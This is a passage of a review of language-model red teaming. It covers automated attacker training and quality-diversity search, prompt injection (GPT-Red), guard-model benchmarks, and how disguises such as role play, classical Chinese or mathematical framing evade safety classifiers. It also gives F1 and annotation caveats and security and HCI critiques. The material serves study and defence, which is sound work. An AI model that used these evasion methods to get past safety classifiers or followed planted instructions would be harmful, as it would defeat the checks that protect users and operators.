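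More recent results with novelty rewards are mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity reward sometimes produced a more successful and more varied attacker, but it made training less stable, and some runs collapsed. Without the reward, the more successful trained attackers also tended to be more varied, though even the best was slightly less varied than the untrained model.

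Another option is to change the training goal instead of adding terms to the reward. *Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. For the three prompts with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probabilities would be 45%, 40% and 15%, so the attacker would still use the weaker prompts. Calculating these probabilities exactly requires the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, which nobody can compute. A bad estimate of that sum can bring the repetition back.

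*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing the sum by training on pairs of prompts. The unknown sum cancels out when one prompt's probability is divided by the other's, so the ratio of their probabilities should equal the ratio of their rewards, here 0.45/0.40 = 0.9/0.8. The paper's attacker had a 92% success rate and found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier GFlowNet method.

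### Keeping the best prompt in each cell

*Quality-diversity search* prevents repetition by comparing each prompt only with others of the same kind. Researchers choose features that describe a prompt and divide each feature into categories. Each combination of categories has a cell in a grid called the *archive*, and the cell keeps only the best prompt found so far. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Samvelyan and colleagues adapted to red teaming.

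A small archive for the shop could sort prompts by the topic of the insult they try to elicit and by the form of the message. Each number is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the chatbot's reply is insulting.

| | Question | Complaint | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.9 | 0.6 | empty |
| Age | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Accent | 0.5 | empty | 0.2 |

One update of the archive goes as follows:

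1. The program picks a parent prompt at random from the archive, for example the complaint about age.
2. It picks a different cell to improve, with a preference for low scores. Here it picks the verse about accent, which has 0.2.
3. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the parent once for each feature. It changes the subject from age to accent and then turns the complaint into verse. If the result still overlaps too much with the parent, as measured by BLEU, the program discards it.
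4. The chatbot answers the new prompt.
5. The judge, another language model, compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. If the new answer is more insulting, the new prompt takes the cell.

Suppose the new prompt wins and scores 0.6. It stays in the archive even though the question about intelligence scores 0.9, because the two are never compared. Seven of the nine cells are still filled, so coverage stays at 78%. The sum of all scores, or *QD-score*, rises from 3.6 to 4.0. If the program had picked an empty cell, the new prompt would have filled it without a comparison.

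Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare answers instead of scoring them because language models' judgements match people's more often on comparisons. A score also has a maximum, so once a prompt reaches it, the search can't rank a better prompt above it.

Their main archive had ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, so it held 100 prompts. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew an unsafe reply from Llama 2-chat 7B and from a small Llama 3 model. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, the figure was 98%. This attack success rate (ASR) covers only the prompts that the search kept to the end, so it is not comparable with the 3.7% from Perez and colleagues, who counted every question.

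The search did better when it took parents from other cells than when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Removing the filter for overlap raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU, here on a scale of 0 to 1, from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the filter, the search found prompts that worked almost anywhere and filled many cells with near copies of them.

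The grid brings a harm taxonomy into the exploration framing. A quality-diversity search can find unknown prompts, but it looks for them within categories that someone chose beforehand, which Samvelyan and colleagues name as a limitation. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which applies the same kind of search to models that grade reasoning, also notes that its 25-cell grid does not cover all possible texts.

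### Training attackers to fill the grid

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine the grid with reinforcement learning. Their method produces trained attackers that can keep generating new prompts, whereas Rainbow Teaming produces a collection of prompts. Their grid crosses 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, giving 154 cells.

They train four attackers, all based on GPT-2, and give each a share of the styles. Every 400 training steps they reassign the styles so that each attacker gets those it already produces most. In each step, an attacker receives a category c and a style s and writes a prompt for that cell. Its reward is the expected value of

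p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)

where the factors are the probability that the reply belongs to the requested category, the probability that the prompt has the requested style, and the probability that the reply is unsafe. If an attacker draws a clearly unsafe reply (0.9) in the right style (0.8) but probably the wrong category (0.1), it earns only 0.07. With the right category (0.9) it would earn 0.65. An attacker therefore gains little by repeating a successful prompt when the request is for something else. The program also stores successful prompts separately for each cell and reuses them in training, so that common kinds of attack do not crowd out rare ones.

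Wang and colleagues compared the method with Rainbow Teaming, with reinforcement learning that rewards only success, and with a GFlowNet. They used three targets and ran each of these methods five times. The table gives average coverage, then the QD-score out of a maximum of 154. It also includes attackers given only supervised training with the cell named in the instruction.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
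|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning for success | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNet | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| Supervised training with named cells | 75%, 64.0 | 83%, 66.3 | 82%, 101.1 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

The full method has the best results throughout, but most of its gain is in breadth. Against Llama-3.1-8B, its average score per filled cell is about 0.69, almost the same as the GFlowNet's 0.70. Coverage includes every cell that holds a prompt, however weak.

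The comparison also favours a method trained on the same grid used to score it. The GFlowNet had no information about the cells, and supervised training that named them was enough to match or beat its coverage. Rainbow Teaming used a grid, but it treats a rewritten prompt as belonging to the cell the mutator targeted. Wang and colleagues instead had judges sort the prompts afterwards, which may explain some of Rainbow Teaming's low coverage.

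To check that the result did not depend on one judge's style labels, they had a different language model relabel the styles and recalculated the QD-scores. Their method still led, with 96.2 against 71.7 for the GFlowNet on Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the original safety scores, so this check does not test whether the replies were harmful.

### Searching without a fixed grid

Shelar and Desell let the groups form during the search. Their program sorts prompts into "species" by similarity, so no one has to list categories first, and it usually draws the parents of new prompts from within a species. Someone still has to choose a measure of similarity, and this choice changed the outcome considerably when they compared embedding distance with a model that judges whether one text implies another, in ten runs of 2,000 prompts each.

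With one of the two grouping methods, the 50 best prompts had the same median score, 0.80, under both measures. But the implication model put nearly all the grouped prompts into a single species, and many of its highest-scoring prompts were variants of a few starting prompts. With embedding distance, the highest-scoring species covered 20 topics. Even so, the 50 best prompts became more alike as the search went on under every combination of measure and grouping method.

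Wallace and colleagues discourage their attacker, GPT-Red, from repeating itself by training it together with several defending models. The attacker receives a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defenders receive one for resisting it and finishing their task. Once the defenders have learned to resist an attack, repeating it earns no reward, so the attacker has to find another. The work mainly concerns *prompt injection*, in which an AI agent reads a web page or file and follows instructions that an outsider planted there.

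GPT-Red, which OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6, found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also succeeded more often than human red teamers in scenarios from a 2025 competition, which differed from those in its training. This took computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

Wallace and colleagues also directly compared searching with sampling. They gave an attacking model without this special training a fixed number of queries to the target. In one condition it made independent attempts, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. For the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often when it could see earlier results, and the difference was clearest when it had many queries.

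## Red teaming as the detection of labelled harms

People who treat red teaming as classification first settle what counts as a failure and which labels to use, because the results mean little without that agreement. Suppose the shop's testers report that they drew 180 insults from its chatbot. If one employee counts sarcasm as an insult and another doesn't, nobody knows what the 180 refers to, or whether 150 next month would be an improvement.

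Labels also make results repeatable. Other researchers can rerun a test on the same labelled replies, compare two detectors reply by reply and dispute individual labels. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stress that people construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics. A labelled dataset at least lets others inspect some of those choices.

Researchers who treat red teaming as detecting labelled harms can also use people's existing conversations with chatbots. These may contain kinds of misuse that someone asked to write attacks would not think of.

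### Building, breaking and fixing a detector

This way of working comes from the moderation of online comments. By the late 2010s, researchers had labelled large collections of tweets, Facebook comments and Wikipedia discussions for hate speech, aggression or insults, and had trained classifiers to reproduce the labels. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied the approach to conversation, partly because of what users had done to Tay. They wanted a detector of offensive messages that would hold up against people trying to get round it, so the detector itself was the target of the attacks. They worked in a loop:

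1. **Build.** The researchers trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments, about 10% of them offensive. On comments it had not seen, its F1 for the offensive class was 83.4. (Papers in this area often multiply F1 by 100.)
2. **Break.** Paid online workers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant not OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online. Workers could earn five points and had two tries at each.
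3. **Fix.** The researchers collected 1,000 messages in this way and trained a new classifier on them together with the Wikipedia comments.
4. **Repeat.** In the next round, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. There were three rounds, and each new classifier learned from the messages of all the rounds so far.

For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. The researchers added nine safe messages to every set for each offensive one. The table gives the F1 score of each classifier on each kind of message.

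| Test messages | Wikipedia comments only | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | With 3,000 ordinary messages instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| Round 1 | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |

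The zeros follow from the rules, since a message entered a round only if those classifiers had missed it. It is fairer to compare the classifier trained through round 3 with the one trained on ordinary messages, because both had the same amount of extra data. On the round 3 messages, the first scored 59.9 and the second 13.7.

Workers also found the later classifiers harder to fool. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of five in round 1 to 2.56 and then 1.6. But the last classifier caught only half of the offensive messages from round 3. It also raised more false alarms than the original classifier, with a precision of 71% on Wikipedia comments compared with 85%.

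The workers' language also changed. About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained a swear word, compared with 3% or fewer in each adversarial round. Workers instead used negation, figures of speech, and remarks that take some knowledge of the world to recognise as rude.

In a further round, workers had to continue an existing conversation. Their average score against the round 3 classifier rose to 2.89, because a remark that is harmless alone can be rude as a reply. For example, one worker told someone who loved reading that reading the menu didn't count. The best classifier trained on these conversations scored 66.4 when given the earlier messages and 59.0 without them.

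### Rare harms in real conversations

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, call their work red teaming, although users make the attacks and a model has to recognise what they were trying to do. The users were talking to Luda, a Korean social chatbot with the persona of a female college student, and posted screenshots in an online fan community. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, had collected 639 of these conversations, which three native Korean speakers had labelled. Choi and colleagues dropped the 30 on which the annotators did not agree and turned the other 609 into text.

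They then gave GPT-4 each conversation, with the title of the user's post, and asked it to choose the user's purpose from six options: harassing Luda, testing its reactions to social issues, trying to extract personal information, treating it as a sexual object to be "tamed", running a technical test, or just chatting.

Choi and colleagues argue that artificial attacks cannot capture the mixture of affection and distrust in these exchanges. This is plausible, but they do not directly compare the exchanges with artificial attacks on Luda. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide firmer evidence in *ToxicChat* that real conversations differ from other labelled material. They labelled 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, a public chatbot, and found about 7% of them toxic. A classifier trained on six earlier datasets combined, from sources such as social media, scored an F1 of 42.7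 on these messages. The same kind of classifier trained on other messages to Vicuna scored 72.1.

Real conversations also show how well a detector avoids false positives. In 300 of the 609 conversations with Luda, the user was not testing anything, but GPT-4 often classified these conversations as tests. The conversations are not typical, however, because users chose which ones to post.

The smallest category, attempts to extract private information, shows why researchers in this tradition prefer F1 to accuracy. It has only 20 cases. GPT-4's accuracy for this category was 0.964, which sounds excellent, but its F1 was 0.312. Only one set of whole numbers fits both figures:

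| | Labelled "private information" | Labelled otherwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chose "private information" | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-4 chose something else | 15 | 582 | 597 |
| Total | 20 | 589 | 609 |

GPT-4 thus missed 15 of the 20 attempts. Nearly all its accuracy comes from the 582 conversations it correctly placed elsewhere. A program that never chose "private information" would be right for 589 of the 609 conversations. Its accuracy of 0.967 would be higher than GPT-4's, but its F1 would be zero because it would detect none of the attempts.

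F1 separates the two because it ignores the correctly unflagged cases. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

which for GPT-4 gives 10 / (10 + 7 + 15) = 0.31. The paper nevertheless describes GPT-4 as good at identifying attempts to extract private information, which does not fit a recall of 25%.

Dinan and colleagues chose the F1 of the offensive class for a similar reason. An alternative is weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to the class's size. On the messages from the three adversarial rounds, the original classifier had a weighted F1 of 84.6 even though it caught none of the offensive messages, because 90% of the test messages were safe and it classified almost all of those correctly.

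### When answering "yes" scores well

F1 can also mislead, especially when harmful cases are common. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, studied chatbots that contradict themselves, for example by disliking spicy food and later claiming to eat it every day. Their dataset has 12,387 short dialogues, of which 6,130 contain a contradiction. One language model detects contradictions in a dialogue and explains where they occur, and another rewrites the faulty lines. They say they approach contradictions "from the defense standpoint", and nobody in the study tries to provoke a chatbot into contradicting itself, so the work is closer to building a judge than to red teaming in the usual sense.

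They tested models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task.

| Model | Accuracy before | Recall before | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 33.6% | 54.2% | 43.2 | 95.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 49.6% | 61.2 | 96.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 64.1% | 79.1% | 69.8 | 95.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 49.9% | 96.1% | 66.7 | 97.5 |

LLaMA3-8B answered "yes" about 94% of the time, which may explain why it seems to start from a better position than Mistral-7B. This rate follows from its accuracy of 49.9% and recall of 96.1% on a test set of 1,291 dialogues with a contradiction and 1,437 without. It recognised only about 120 of the consistent dialogues.

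A program that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 1,291/2,728, or 0.473, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.473 × 1 / (0.473 + 1) = 0.64

LLaMA3-8B's 66.7 is barely above that, and its published accuracy and recall imply an F1 of 64.5. The older, smaller models BERT and RoBERTa were correct about two-thirds of the time but had F1 scores of 65.2 and 64.1, so by F1 alone they look no better than a program that doesn't read the dialogues.

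More generally, if a share *b* of the cases is harmful, flagging every case gives an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*). This baseline is 0.64 on this test set but only 0.06 for the 20 privacy cases among the 609 conversations with Luda, so an F1 score means little without it.

The F1 of a real detector also depends on the share of harmful cases. The shop's judge, which catches 90% of insults and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies, had an F1 of 0.64 when a tenth of the replies were insults. Its F1 would be 0.90 if half were insults, and 0.15 if one in a hundred were, because false alarms would then outnumber correctly flagged insults eleven to one. A balanced test set can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it would be on a shop's actual traffic.

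Fine-tuning greatly improved the models' accuracy in Wen and colleagues' study, but some of the improvement probably has little to do with detecting contradictions. The researchers classified the untuned models' replies by looking for set phrases such as "does not contain a contradiction", whereas fine-tuning taught the models to answer simply "yes" or "no". LLaMA2-7B's accuracy before fine-tuning was 33.6%, worse than a coin toss, which suggests that it had trouble with the form of its answers as well as with logic.

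Another worry is that a fine-tuned model could have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style. ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the others came from two existing collections, which the researchers assumed to be free of contradictions. But the detector probably responds to more than style. After a model rewrote the contradictory lines, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B found contradictions in as few as 4% of dialogues, compared with 49% before, although parts of ChatGPT's text remained.

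A correct "yes" also doesn't show that a model has understood the problem. Fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B had the highest F1, 97.5, but only 80% of its explanations were close enough to the reference explanations to count as satisfactory. Fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B had a lower F1, but 87% of its explanations were satisfactory.

### Disagreement about the labels

The annotators who labelled the conversations with Luda agreed with a kappa of 0.65 on the type of conversation and 0.60 on the user's purpose. Given how often each purpose occurs, a kappa of 0.60 means two annotators chose the same purpose for a little over 70% of the conversations. GPT-4 matched the final labels only 38% of the time, so disagreement between people can explain some of its errors but not most of them.

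The annotators' disagreement would matter more for a better model. A model that matched 95% of the labels would agree with them much more often than the annotators agreed with one another. It might have learned how this team settled close calls, and it could score lower on another team's labels. Dropping the 30 conversations on which the annotators could not agree also makes the test easier than real use, which includes unclear cases.

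Some of the disagreement among annotators may be impossible to resolve. Cho and colleagues found that the content of a conversation does not necessarily show why the user was testing the chatbot. Someone who asks how tall the chatbot Luda is may be trying to get personal details or making small talk, and more careful annotators could not tell which from the text.

High raw agreement can hide the same problem when harm is rare. Four researchers labelled a trial set of 720 messages for *ToxicChat* and agreed 96% of the time. But about 7% of the messages were toxic, and two people who each marked 7% at random would agree on about 87% of the messages. If the 96% is the agreement between pairs of annotators, kappa is (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866), or about 0.71.

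The choice of dataset can matter even more than disagreement within one. *RealGuard* (2026) reports the F1 of Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, on five collections of labelled replies, with scores of 89.0 on one and 43.7 on another. The collections differ in their contents as well as in how people labelled them, so differences in definition don't explain the whole gap. Because scores can vary this much, a judge's F1 is incomplete without the name of the dataset.

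### Safety classifiers in 2026

Companies now place classifiers like these, called *guardrails* or *guard models*, in front of chatbots to screen users' messages and the replies. They do well on familiar material. According to *Omni-UBench* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model, has F1 scores of 82 and 93 on the widely used benchmarks *ToxicChat* and Aegis 2.0. Training on a different dataset doesn't necessarily lower scores much. The classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) scored 87.5 on Aegis 2.0 after training on matching data and 82.1 after training on other data.

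New kinds of input cause much larger drops. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on six threats that a product from the security company Sangfor, which employs some of the researchers, had missed. Three were new ways of disguising harmful requests, such as role play or rewriting them in classical Chinese. The other three were subjects the product had not covered, including help with gambling and false claims about national territory. The table shows average F1 scores.

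| Guard model | Six established benchmarks | Six new threats | Lowest score on a new threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.2 | 46.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 66.2 | 21.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.4 | 72.9 | 10.6 |
| Sangfor's guard, March 2026 | 85.3 | 58.3 | 21.6 |
| Sangfor's guard after six updates | 86.8 | 97.9 | 96.2 |

The comparison favours Sangfor, which chose the threats and then trained its guard on them. The guard's low starting score also results from this selection, since Sangfor chose threats the guard was known to fail on. All three outside models did worst on claims about territory. Countries differ on which of these claims count as misinformation, so the scores may partly reflect a different definition of harm.

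The role-play threat is another case where F1 makes a guard look better than it is. Sangfor's original guard had an F1 of 84 even though it blocked 67% of the harmless role-play messages, which would make it useless for many customers. Judging from the published error rates, about two-thirds of the test messages were harmful, so a guard that blocked every message would have scored about 80.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found an even larger drop for an individual model. Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Young suspects that the guard models had seen many of the public prompts in training. The new prompts, many of them framed as business or research requests, may also be harder. Because 135 of the 145 were harmful, a guard that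 refused every prompt would have scored 93%, so the result shows how many attacks a guard misses but very little about false alarms.

Disguising familiar requests has a milder effect on a guard trained to handle it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.95 on one set of plain requests and 0.85 on a larger test with disguised ones. On the larger test, the guard caught 2,798 of 3,162 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 607 of 8,717 harmless ones. Changes in input format can lower performance more. In *UniGuard* (2026), a small model trained to handle unfamiliar formats beat a Qwen3Guard model of the same size by 57 F1 points on a test of AI agents' behaviour.

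### Harms that nobody has labelled yet

These drops support an obvious objection to the classification framing, that a detector trained on labelled examples may miss a harm nobody has recognised. Researchers usually reply that they can keep collecting examples by asking people to attack the detector, as Dinan and colleagues did. Their definition of "offensive" was loose enough to include remarks that no taxonomy listed, and the attacks brought in different kinds of messages. In samples of 100 messages, 60% of the ordinary offensive messages were bullying, compared with 28% of those from the first adversarial round. Messages aimed at a protected group, such as a religion or ethnicity, rose from 16% to 25%.

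Ming and colleagues describe a faster version of the same loop, which Sangfor has used since April 2026. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless conversations of that kind, and a program removes faulty ones and keeps those that are difficult for the current guard. The company trains a new guard and releases it if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and its score has not dropped by more than five points on any earlier threat. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

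But each update mostly fixed the threat it was for, and its labels gave only limited protection against later threats. The guard's F1 on gambling was 52 at the start and 60 after three updates for other threats, then rose to 99 once gambling examples were in the training data. Its F1 on requests disguised as mathematics rose from 58 to 69 over five updates for other threats, then to 97 after an update for that threat.

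The loop therefore depends on someone noticing each new threat. Sangfor's staff learn of new disguises from customers, research papers, security forums and their own red teaming. They learn of new subjects mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through. Sangfor also runs an automatic check for subjects that nobody has named. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers, measures its distance from the nearest training examples, and groups the conversations that are unusually far away. When a group reaches 30 conversations, staff read it and decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless new topic or noise before anyone can label it.

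## How security, human-computer interaction and the humanities see the task

Exploration and classification both treat a test as a set of prompts and replies. Security specialists also ask who would attack the system, what the attacker wants, and whether talking to the chatbot is the easiest way to get it. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) ask who is using the model when it fails, and in what situation. In the humanities, at least one literary scholar objects to treating failures only as things to fix.

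### A goal, an adversary and a whole system

In security, a red team plays a particular opponent. According to Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, the team and the organisation that owns the system first agree on *rules of engagement*, which set the scope, the legal limits and what the team will report. They also agree on a *threat model*, which describes the opponent's goals, resources and usual methods. The team then acts as that opponent probably would.

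Suppose the shop's chatbot can look up orders. The threat model might be a stalker who knows a customer's name, wants the customer's address and has no technical training. The team would try to get the chatbot to reveal the address, but it would also phone customer service and guess order numbers on the parcel-tracking page. If that page shows the address to anyone who enters a valid number, the stalker doesn't need the chatbot, and a search through prompts would not find the flaw.

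Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers take the weakest route into a system, whether or not it runs through a language model. Parts that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. A system can still be secure when one of its parts is not. For example, a chatbot that is easy to trick can't leak addresses it can't access.

They draw on a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on red teaming in cybersecurity. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning the system for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a similar comparison, which found that most work on generative AI concentrates on jailbreaks, with little threat modelling and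 inconsistent metrics.

Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to start before there is a system to attack. They divide it into "micro-level" work, which tests the model, and "macro-level" work, which examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. The shop might find that a clearer returns page would make the chatbot unnecessary. At retirement, the team would ask who still holds the customers' conversations.

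Security-minded writers disagree about how much the adversary matters. Sinha and colleagues call imitating adversaries the defining feature of red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues see it as a broader exercise in critical thinking that also involves lawyers and managers, and they reject the idea of collecting clever ways to break a product. Their version would cover a chatbot that starts misquoting the returns policy after an update, which can happen without an attacker.

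Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak research pursues small gains in attack success rate (ASR) rather than considering consequences, and that some of it ignores whether an attacker could find the same information through a web search. They would rank weaknesses by how much harm they could do and how likely someone is to exploit them. Suppose 18% of the testers' prompts get an insult from the shop's chatbot and 0.1% get an address. Ranking by ASR would put insults first. But the shop might expect 500 insults a year, each costing it £10 in lost custom, and a 5% chance each year that a stalker gets an address, which would cause £400,000 of damage. The expected annual losses are then £5,000 from insults and £20,000 from addresses.

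This ranking is only as accurate as the 5% estimate, which the shop can't measure directly. Security teams base such estimates on records of real attacks, but a new kind of system has few such records. Rankings are also hard to compare between shops, since a shop with different opponents and software would get a different ranking from the same chatbot.

Some researchers think AI differs so much from other software that procedures borrowed from security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems. Majumdar and colleagues concede that security practice may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically. A prompt that works once in a thousand attempts is harder to report as a flaw, or to confirm as fixed, than the flaw in the tracking page, which works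 every time.

### Whether red teaming can be open-ended

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports a consensus in earlier work that red teaming needs a target goal and is not open-ended, citing a 2023 report from the security company Trail of Bits. Taken literally, this excludes much of what people in the exploration framing do, such as trying to cover the whole space of possible queries. The paper's own interviews suggest instead that red teaming can be open-ended.

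In December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, the researchers interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each one to suggest others. The group included a penetration tester, research scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers used *grounded theory*, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand.

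In the resulting account, people who red team language models look for the models' limits, mean no harm, work by hand and build on one another's discoveries. They also have an "alchemist mindset", meaning they try things without knowing why they work. Most did it for fun, and they generally tinkered without a set goal, although some set themselves a game, such as getting the model to suggest crimes. Professionals looked for ways the model could fail, while hobbyists often wanted to make it obey. One interviewee called the manual work "different in spirit from cybersecurity red teaming".

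These interviews show that many people who helped to establish language model red teaming worked without a fixed goal. They don't refute the security view, which is about how organisations ought to test their systems. Inie and colleagues recruited people who posted jailbreaks in public, at a time when formal red teams for language models barely existed.

The conflict is also narrower than the word "open-ended" suggests, because both approaches have a goal. A security team sets the goal and leaves the route open, while in an automated search like that of Perez and colleagues, the judge defines what counts as a failure. The disagreement is over which prompts deserve attention. A search that rewards novelty would score a complaint in verse highly because nobody has tried one, whereas a security team would ask which opponent would write in verse. The two approaches can be combined, as in OpenAI's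 GPT-Red, which searches mainly within prompt-injection scenarios.

A threat model saves effort by ruling out some threats, but it can miss the abuse that matters most, as Microsoft's preparations for Tay did. Sinha and colleagues allow researchers to use speculative threat models to discover new kinds of attack, as long as the threat models stay grounded in reality.

### Who is using the system, where and for how long

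Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the practitioners they interviewed treated risk as if it were the same for everyone. Context affected even simple judgements. One interviewee, P17, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between P17's home country and the place where P17 did research. Another, P18, described asking a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use harms eyesight. The English reply was sarcastic and alarming, while the Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on.

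The participants rarely asked whom a reply might harm, for example whether the user was a child. None reported red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although P8 said that only professionals could judge whether a model's account of making poison gas was accurate.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues make three recommendations:

1. **Design situated scenarios.** They would constrain the search to the needs of particular communities, the setting in which people use the system and the kind of interaction. Many teenagers use chatbots as companions, for instance, so a test could start from the conversations they actually have.
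2. **Define and evaluate risks with domain experts.** Experts and the people affected would help to write the categories, instead of testers taking them from a general taxonomy.
3. **Evaluate compositional risk.** This is the harm that comes from a series of steps that are harmless individually. Evaluators would follow a conversation as it unfolds and look for the point where it turns harmful.

For the shop, a scenario might involve an 80-year-old customer who spends twenty minutes trying to return a present. The chatbot repeats the same instructions a little more slowly each time. No single reply is insulting, but the customer ends up feeling stupid. A search that judges one reply at a time would miss this, as would a classifier trained on labelled replies. The shop would report how often such conversations go wrong for customers like this one, how badly, and after how many turns, instead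 of reporting ASR or F1.

The interviews show what practitioners leave out, but not that situated tests would find more or worse failures. The evidence on longer conversations is stronger. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English. The drawback of their approach is that a scenario about older customers provides little information about teenagers, so the shop would need new scenarios and new participants for each group.

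### Steering testers and matching annotators

Researchers at Google DeepMind put several of these ideas into practice before that study appeared. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a model. A program assembled the instructions for each conversation from up to five parameters:

- a rule from the model's safety policy that the tester should make it break
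- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- a use case, such as searching for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a target group defined by race, gender or both

Two annotators then rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and gave their reasons. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read both explanations and added a rating. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When a conversation targeted a demographic group, the annotators normally belonged to that group. To see whether this mattered, the researchers also gave some of these conversations to annotators outside the group. The table shows how often each set of annotators said the model had definitely or probably broken the rule. The *p*-value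 is the probability of a difference at least that large if group membership had no effect on the ratings.

| Rule | Annotators outside the group | Annotators in the group | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | 0.37 |
| Both together | 39% | 45% | 0.01 |

One of the figures for outside annotators must be wrong, because a combined rate can't be lower than both of its parts. The paper's text gives a different combined rate, 30%. The size of the overall gap is therefore uncertain. Only hate speech shows a significant difference on its own. Annotators in the group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Those outside it seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's remark.

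In Weidinger and colleagues' study, whether testers belonged to the group they attacked mattered less than who judged the replies. Members of each group wrote half the attacks on it, and their attacks did not differ significantly in success from those by outsiders.

Even with matching, annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.50. Some of the disagreement arose because the instructions were unclear, for example about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule.

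Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of the STAR conversations with those from two earlier exercises that gave testers more freedom, one by Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. They sorted similar-sized samples into 20 clusters. The three largest clusters held 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The detailed instructions directed testers to the intended topics, mainly gender, race and medicine, but did not spread them over more topics. None of the exercises matched what real users complained about. About 30% of the conversations users flagged concerned advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of the STAR conversations and an even smaller share in the other two exercises.

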